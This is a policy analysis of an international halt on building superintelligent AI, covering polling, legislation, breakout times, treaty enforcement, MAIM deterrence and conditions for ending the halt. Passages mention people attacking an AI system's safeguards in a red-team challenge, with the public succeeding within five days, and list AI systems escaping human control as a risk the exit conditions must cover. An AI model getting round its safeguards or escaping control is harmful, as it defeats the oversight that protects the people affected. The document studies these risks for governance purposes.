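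Governments might not have to compensate everyone. The US Constitution requires payment when the government takes private property, and in 2015 the Supreme Court applied this even to raisins that officials had ordered growers to hand over. Courts are much less likely to require payment when Congress bans a product. The US government could therefore probably order Nvidia to stop making AI chips without compensating it, but would have to pay for chips it confiscated. Companies will have sold 53 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. Buying them all would cost less than $1.6 trillion, the total at $30,000 each, because newer chips provide more computing per dollar and used ones are worth less, but the cost would still be enormous. The MIRI draft avoids most of it by letting owners keep their chips under supervision.

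Politicians might want to pay more than the law requires to get votes. In 2004 Congress approved about $10 billion over ten years to buy out tobacco growers, who had powerful supporters in the Senate. Nvidia alone made more than $100 billion in profit in its last financial year, so a similar deal for the AI industry would have to put workers, suppliers and allied countries ahead of shareholders. The richest tenth of American households own nearly nine-tenths of the country's shares, and few voters would want to compensate them in full.

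### What voters say

Several pollsters asked Americans about AI in 2025 and 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September survey by AP-NORC, a polling centre run with the Associated Press. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) covers slowing and stopping AI, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers danger and safety standards. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a survey of voters about superintelligence. Gallup and the Future of Life Institute asked about similar choices in 2025.

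| Poll | Date | Who answered | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | April–May 2025 | 3,128 US adults | Keeping safety rules even if AI develops more slowly | 80% in favour |
| Future of Life Institute | September–October 2025 | 2,000 US adults | When anyone should develop superhuman AI | 64% said never, or not until it is proven safe and controllable |
| CBS News | September 2026 | Americans | Slowing or stopping AI | Most want to slow it but not stop it |
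| Labow | September 2026 | US adults | The speed of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September 2026 | Americans | AI as a threat to human survival | 73% concerned |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September 2026 | Americans | Independent safety standards for AI companies | 86% in favour |
| Mousicos | Published 30 October 2026 | US voters | Companies building superintelligent AI | Over half opposed |

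Support is highest for safety standards and lowest for stopping AI altogether. The results on superintelligence can be consistent with the CBS finding, because a person can oppose building superintelligence and still want better medical software. Such a person might like the MIRI draft, which forbids building superintelligence and is meant to preserve existing AI. The 64 per cent figure from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition, combines people who would never allow superhuman AI with people who would allow it once it is proven safe, but both groups would probably accept a conditional halt.

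The poll results don't show how people would respond if a treaty threatened their savings, or if they learned that Chinese inspectors would enter American data centres. Support would probably fall, perhaps by a lot. But fear of China may be less decisive than Trump assumes. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC survey thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half thought the same about competing with China.

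Two-thirds of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but few thought either major party would do better. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) also stresses this lack of confidence, which matters for a treaty because voters who see no difference between the parties can't easily reward one for supporting a halt. Many also care more about other effects of AI. A Minnesota truck driver told the Associated Press that his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks.

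Data centres had become a prominent issue in several major races before the November 2026 midterm elections. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says that hostility to data centres is largely an outlet for broader economic fears. If he is right, a candidate can win votes by opposing a local data centre without gaining a mandate for a treaty on superintelligence. It is not yet clear whether concern about superintelligence itself changed many votes.

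### Bills, moratoria and orders from the White House

Two proposals in Congress would do part of what a treaty would require. Sanders and Casar's bill would ban superintelligence. In March 2026, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed pausing the construction of AI data centres nationwide until Congress enacted safeguards. Neither proposal has become law, and a treaty would be even harder to pass because two-thirds of the Senate must approve it.

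States have passed milder laws. California, New York and Illinois now require leading developers to disclose safety information, and Anthropic supported all three laws. In 2024, California's legislature passed a stronger bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A state law can't control what happens elsewhere, and in the New York State Assembly letter on pacing, state lawmakers called coordination between the companies probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

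Local bans on data centres have the same limitation. They can protect a town's water and electricity supplies, but they mostly change where the chips are installed. St Charles, a city in Missouri, stopped considering new data centres for a year in August 2025. Maine's legislature voted for a statewide pause on large data centres in April 2026, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. Singapore stopped approving new data centres from 2019 to 2022, and many developers built across the border in Malaysia instead.

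Lawmakers of both parties resist attempts to prevent AI regulation. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Amodei had opposed the ban and now wants any federal AI law to leave states free to go further. Of the bills he supports, the Chip Security Act may be the most useful to a future treaty, because it would require exported chips to report their locations. Its sponsors want to stop chip smuggling to China, which gives it a much better chance of passing than a bill to restrain American companies.

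The president can already restrain AI companies without a new law. In the summer of 2026, the Trump administration used export controls to force Anthropic to suspend two of its leading models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks. Officials also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These orders limited access to finished models and did not stop training, but the companies complied despite the cost. A president who wanted a halt could probably start with similar orders while asking Congress for a treaty. A successor could withdraw the orders just as quickly, and by then investors would have spent months lobbying to recover their money.

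## Enforcing a halt and deciding when it ends

If one president can order a halt and the next can cancel it, other governments will want to know what happens to a country that never joins the agreement, cheats while remaining a member, or withdraws openly. Most peaceful responses work slowly, and a country that already owns millions of AI chips might finish the work the halt was meant to prevent before those responses had any effect.

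### How long a breakout would take

A country's breakout time consists of getting enough chips and then running them until it has built ASI. If the training takes C FLOP and the country has N H100-equivalents at 50 per cent utilisation, the running time in seconds is

C ÷ (N × 9.9×10^14).

Nobody knows C, so the table uses an assumed value of 10^28 FLOP, twenty times the compute used to train Grok 4. The other assumptions are that the United States has 72 per cent and China 10 per cent of the 53 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2026, and that each could use a tenth of its share for one training run.

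| What the country has when it breaks out | Time to perform 10^28 FLOP |
|---|---|
| 3.8 million H100-equivalents (a tenth of the American share) | 1 month |
| 530,000 H100-equivalents (a tenth of the Chinese share) | 7 months |
| 100,000 H100-equivalents | 3 years 2 months |
| No chips, but factories that make 530,000 a year | 13 months |
| No chips and no factories | Perhaps a decade or more, according to Scher and colleagues |

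A country that kept its existing AI chips could break out of a treaty faster because it could skip the slowest step, building a chip industry, which other countries would see. Scrapping the chips but leaving the factories intact would add little to the time a country needed to break out. Leaving the chips in place would also favour the United States, which would break out seven times faster than China.

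Removing both chips and factories gives the longest warning, but it makes any hidden chips more valuable. If no other AI chips existed, a secret cluster of 100,000 chips would be the largest in the world, and nobody could quickly build a rival. If governments instead keep their chips under monitoring, any government that cheats knows the others can resume development within weeks. That discourages cheating, but one violation could also restart the race.

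Scher and colleagues mention ways to slow a breakout while keeping the chips. American and Chinese officials could install switches that let each country permanently shut off the other's clusters. Manufacturers could build chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing a licence. With weekly licences, the American cluster in the table would finish less than a quarter of its run before shutting down. Countries could also put important data centres on a third country's territory, where others could seize them. But the chips already in use have no such locks, and a defence ministry would be unlikely to welcome a switch that a rival or a hacker could trigger by mistake.

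### Countries that never join

The first response to a country that refuses to join is to refuse to sell it chips or the tools to make them. The MIRI Technical Governance Team expects this to be very effective if the coalition includes the United States, China and their close allies, because countries outside it could not make state-of-the-art chips and their existing chips would wear out. A country with 50,000 H100-equivalents would need more than six years to perform 10^28 FLOP, and many of its chips would fail before then.

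Members could then add sanctions, visa bans and a ban on importing AI services from holdouts, whose companies could otherwise undercut firms that pay for compliance. The MIRI team also proposes incentives for holdouts to join, such as use of the coalition's supervised computing clusters and help with the cost of monitoring, which burdens small economies more.

None of this stops researchers from moving abroad, so the MIRI draft's research ban also applies to member countries' citizens there. The MIRI team wants researchers who move to know they still risk arrest. The team concedes that better algorithms could eventually cancel the coalition's advantage in chips, but thinks a country with little computing power would need many years to reach that point.

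The United States also has some legal power over data centres abroad, because a government can regulate its own companies wherever they operate. It could order an American cloud provider to keep records of large computing jobs or refuse to run them. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examined 775 data-centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18 per cent of the projects, but these accounted for 48 per cent of the total investment value. Chinese companies operated 8 per cent of the projects, which accounted for 5 per cent of the value.

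These figures are rough because Richardson and colleagues stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024, included planned projects, and could not identify an operator for 36 per cent of the value. A US order may fail if the host government sends police to take over the building. The operator could cut off remote access and software support, but the chips would remain in the host country. Such orders are therefore better suited to stopping a holdout's companies from quietly renting computing power than to stopping a determined government.

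As a last resort, the MIRI draft provides for cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes against members and non-members alike. It cites the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. That article refers to an armed attack, and many international lawyers would probably not count a training run as one. A Security Council resolution would be a much better legal basis, if none of the five permanent members vetoed it.

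### Members that cheat

Members have already accepted inspections, so other governments can start by asking questions. Under the MIRI draft, a country must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the Executive Council then calls a short-notice inspection, the country must admit inspectors within 24 hours. The council can respond to a violation by requiring more monitoring, taking away chips or calling for sanctions. This process is fast for a treaty, since the Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for the first reply. It may be fast enough for a violation that takes seven months, but sanctions would have little time to work on one that takes only a month.

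Cutting off new chips works less well against a member that cheats than against a country that refuses to join, because the cheat may already have hidden what it needs. Article XII of the draft therefore lets any member act on its own if it has credible evidence that someone is trying to build ASI. That member may sabotage the project or seize or destroy the chips, and the other members promise not to retaliate. It must state publicly what it is attacking and what would make it stop, and it may not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government.

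The council reviews such attacks afterwards, but the United States and China could each veto a finding against itself, so the limits on force would mainly restrain other countries. A government can also be wrong about what it has found, as the United States was about Iraq's weapons in 2003.

### Members that leave

Many arms treaties allow a member to withdraw if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. The MIRI draft also allows this, with 12 months' notice, but the departing country must first remove or disable its large clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment under supervision. If it later tries to build ASI, the remaining members may still attack the project. Scher and colleagues say they found no earlier treaty with exit terms this strict.

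North Korea's departure from the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is the reason to want them. North Korea gave notice of withdrawal in March 1993, after inspectors found signs of undeclared plutonium. The following year the Clinton administration considered bombing the reactor site at Yongbyon, but feared a war in which North Korean artillery would kill huge numbers of people around Seoul. It instead negotiated a freeze on plutonium production, which lasted eight years with inspectors on site. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002, announced its withdrawal again in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions five days after the test, but North Korea kept building bombs. Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that many governments still don't recognise the withdrawal.

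The negotiated freeze gained more time than the sanctions did. Other governments also had nearly four years between the withdrawal and the test, whereas a country with a large stock of AI chips might give them weeks or months. The MIRI exit terms would solve the problem of short warning only if the departing government obeyed them. A government that wanted to race would keep its chips and expel the inspectors, leaving the others to deal with an open violation.

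Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal instead of twelve. A frontier data centre has been built in as little as four months, and he worries that an outsider might suddenly build one while members were still waiting to be released from their own limits. If no outsider could realistically develop frontier AI, he would leave out the withdrawal clause.

### What bombs and computer viruses have achieved

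Israel has twice destroyed a foreign nuclear reactor from the air. In June 1981 its jets bombed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that was under international inspection. Iraq responded with a much larger secret programme to enrich uranium, which ended only with the Gulf War of 1991 and the inspections that followed. In September 2007 Israel destroyed a secret reactor in Syria, which Syria never rebuilt.

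Sabotage has a mixed record. Stuxnet, a computer virus reportedly created by the United States and Israel, broke about a thousand centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant around 2010. Iran replaced them, and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists Stuxnet as a precedent for sabotaging AI projects, along with Allied operations against Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and American cyberattacks on North Korea's. The Allied operations helped deprive Germany of heavy water, but North Korea built nuclear weapons despite the cyberattacks.

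The attacks on Iran in June 2025 did far more damage than Stuxnet. Israel bombed nuclear sites for twelve days, and the United States joined after nine. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes Iran's enrichment plants other than the one at Isfahan as destroyed or badly damaged. Inspectors don't know exactly where the Isfahan plant is. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025, and IAEA inspectors planned to visit the next day, when the bombing began.

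The agency has also lost track of Iran's most dangerous uranium. According to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026), the agency's last estimate was 440.9 kilograms, as of 13 June 2025, and it can't establish how much there is now or where it is. That amount would be enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it a little further.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in 2026. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) reports that in November the Iranian government told the UN nuclear agency it would not discuss new inspections while President Trump was threatening more strikes. The government also complained about an American offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme. Offers to pay AI whistleblowers could draw similar objections. A bill to leave the NPT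 reached the presiding board of Iran's parliament in September, according to Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026), and members were still debating withdrawal in November, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026).

Force has usually delayed weapons programmes without ending them, and in Iran it has led to inspectors losing much of their access. An attack on a data centre might have a more lasting effect if governments controlled chip production and the country attacked could not buy replacements. But the attack would not destroy the researchers' knowledge, and they could copy a model's weights to another site beforehand.

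### Who could stop the United States or China

All of these attacks were on weaker countries. The United States and China have nuclear weapons and Security Council vetoes, and the MIRI draft would also give them vetoes in the Executive Council. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands could stop supplying American companies with chips and tools, but they depend on the United States for their defence, and the companies would keep the chips they already had. In practice, only the United States and China could enforce a halt against each other.

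In 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). They argue that a country with sole control of artificial superintelligence (ASI) could dominate its rivals, and that a country that lost control of ASI would endanger them too. A great power would therefore disrupt a rival's project before it succeeded, first by covertly interfering with training runs, then by open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by striking data centres. If both sides expected this, neither would try to build ASI. Under MAIM, countries threaten to act before a rival succeeds, rather than to retaliate after an attack as in nuclear deterrence.

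Michael Mazarr of RAND doubts that the threat is credible. He points out in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that AI companies have lax security, that their data centres are too large and hot to bury easily, and that a powerful state could block chip supplies for months or years. A hacker could ruin one training run without bombing anything, but the company could start again with better defences, so the attacks would have to keep succeeding.

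Governments would also have to know when to attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that they can't observe each other's progress as reliably as MAIM requires. Hendrycks and Khoja would treat fully autonomous AI research as the clearest warning sign, and they think deterrence can work without an exact threshold. They add that poor visibility makes a race to ASI dangerous with or without MAIM. That is true, but MAIM depends on good visibility more than most plans do. Even METR, which worked inside Anthropic with the company's permission, could only roughly estimate how much Anthropic's research had sped up.

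Another objection is that the penalty is too small. Critics at RAND and MIRI argue that a country whose project is sabotaged ends up roughly where it would have been if it had halted, so it may as well try. In the earlier formula for cheating, the loss L is then close to zero, so the chance of being stopped has to be close to 100 per cent to deter anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that some governments might race anyway. But they would have to spend heavily on protecting their projects, which would slow them down and show their rivals what they were doing.

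That protection could make the situation worse. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which prefers deterrence to racing, warns that if AI projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would be left. Hendrycks and Khoja want countries to avoid protection that a rival would see as a drastic escalation. But AI companies need good security to keep criminals and terrorists from stealing their models, and much of that security would also keep out foreign saboteurs.

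Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that they invest in intelligence gathering and in defences against misuse. He expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and in many small steps, so no single moment would be worth starting a war over. The acceleration at Anthropic in 2026 makes a sudden lead somewhat easier to imagine, but the Chinese government has not publicly reacted to that acceleration as MAIM predicts.

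MAIM would be a poor replacement for a treaty because it sets no limits on chips or training and provides no inspectors, and other countries could carry on unless someone threatened them as well. It could work better as support for a treaty. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, the threat of sabotage is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can disrupt it. Inspections would help each side see what the other is doing. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves describe deterrence as a route to enforceable agreements, and Article XII of the MIRI draft already puts much the same threat into legal language.

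### Surveillance and concentrated power

Enforcing a halt would give governments powers they could abuse. Under the MIRI draft, officials would register chips, track where former AI researchers work, place auditors in some companies and punish people for prohibited research. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments consider treating a deliberate attempt to build ASI as a crime against humanity. A repressive government could use these powers to watch scientists it distrusted or deny computing power to its critics, and cite the treaty when anyone objected.

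Scher and colleagues accept this risk but think racing to ASI is a much greater one. They expect that if a company built an ASI it could control, perhaps one to ten people would hold more power than anyone has ever had. They point out that the American government already inspects nuclear plants, restricts some research and conducts extensive surveillance. To prevent abuse, they suggest defining the new powers narrowly, making their use transparent and putting them under the control of several countries.

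The comparison is convincing only to someone who thinks ASI could arrive soon. Someone who expects it in fifty years would be accepting real police powers now to prevent a distant dictatorship. The proposed safeguards would also offer little protection in a country without independent courts.

The surveillance would at least be fairly narrow at first. The limit of sixteen H100s would exempt ordinary computers, and most of the burden would fall on companies and some tens of thousands of researchers. But Scher and colleagues warn that if methods kept improving, consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they think monitoring them would be wrong even if it were possible. The research ban is probably the most illiberal part of the draft, but by preventing those improvements it would also avoid the need to extend surveillance to people's homes.

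### Would progress jump when the halt ended?

Some opponents of a pause argue that chips and ideas would accumulate during the halt and developers would use them all at once when it ended, leaving society less time to adapt than if progress had been steady.

The size of the jump would depend on what the halt had stopped. Suppose the halt begins at the end of 2026, with Grok 4 still the largest model, and lasts five years. When it ends, developers put a tenth of the world's chips into one two-month training run. Before the halt, training runs grew about fivefold a year and methods improved about threefold a year, for a combined gain of about 15-fold a year.

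| During the five-year halt | Gain from the first two-month run | Equivalent at the earlier pace |
|---|---|---|
| The chip stock stays the same size and a research ban mostly works | 94-fold | 1.7 years of progress |
| The chip stock stays the same size and research continues | 13,000-fold | 3.5 years |
| The chip stock grows 2.5-fold a year and research continues | 1.3 million-fold | 5.2 years |

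The opponents are right about the last row, a cap on training runs with no other limits. Once the cap ended, developers would make five years of progress in two months and end up about where they would have been without a halt. Society would have had five more years to prepare, but would then have almost no time to react. A halt that also covered chips and research would cause a much smaller jump.

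These figures probably overstate the effect of stored ideas, because developers would need time to test them and many methods that work on small models fail on large ones. Governments can also raise the limit in steps instead of abolishing it, as Finke proposes. If they let training runs grow fivefold a year, the runs would grow no faster than they did before the halt.

A gradual exit is possible only if the treaty survives until the halt is due to end. If a major power withdrew and the treaty collapsed, everyone would race to develop AI with whatever chips they had. Even if the treaty lasted, developers who were sure the limits would expire could use the last year or two to prepare for a rush. Either case could cause a sudden jump in AI development, which is a good reason to limit chip production during a halt and to avoid ending all restrictions on a fixed date.

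### Deciding when to lift the limits

Scher and colleagues suggest several possible conditions for ending a halt. Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend, might need years of demonstrated success and a consensus that their methods would work for ASI. Governments might also need strong controls on misuse and a single, internationally monitored project to continue development. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that the halt could end in a worse way, with leaders fearing a rival's secret project so much that they abandon the agreement and build ASI themselves.

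Finke searched earlier weapons and environmental treaties for guidance, but found none that specified exactly what had to be achieved before the whole treaty ended. He then graded several kinds of condition for ending a halt. An accurate condition is met only when AI development has become safe enough to resume, and a verifiable one leaves no doubt about whether it has been met.

| Condition for relaxing or leaving the agreement | Accuracy | Verifiability | Respect for sovereignty | Precedent |
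|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress on safety and social preparation | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

Finke gives accuracy the most weight, which favours the last condition, but nobody yet knows how to measure that kind of progress. In one test he describes, people spent 3,000 hours attacking an AI system's safeguards, and none of them got harmful answers in every one of the ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. The simpler conditions could be manipulated to prolong the halt. Someone could cause an AI incident on purpose, or a country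 whose participation the global project needed could refuse to join.

He recommends starting with a fixed period of five years. Governments would set up a new organisation at the start to work out conditions for relaxing the limits during that time. The conditions would have to cover catastrophic misuse, severe social disruption and AI systems that escape human control. If the member states could not agree on these conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

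Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, and their own MIRI draft has no end date. Under Finke's plan, a halt that began in August 2028 would reach its deadline in August 2033. A government that wanted to resume development could then reject every proposed condition and refuse an extension, whereas under the MIRI draft it would have to withdraw and give up its chips. Governments would probably find a fixed term easier to sign, because their rivals could not prolong the halt indefinitely.
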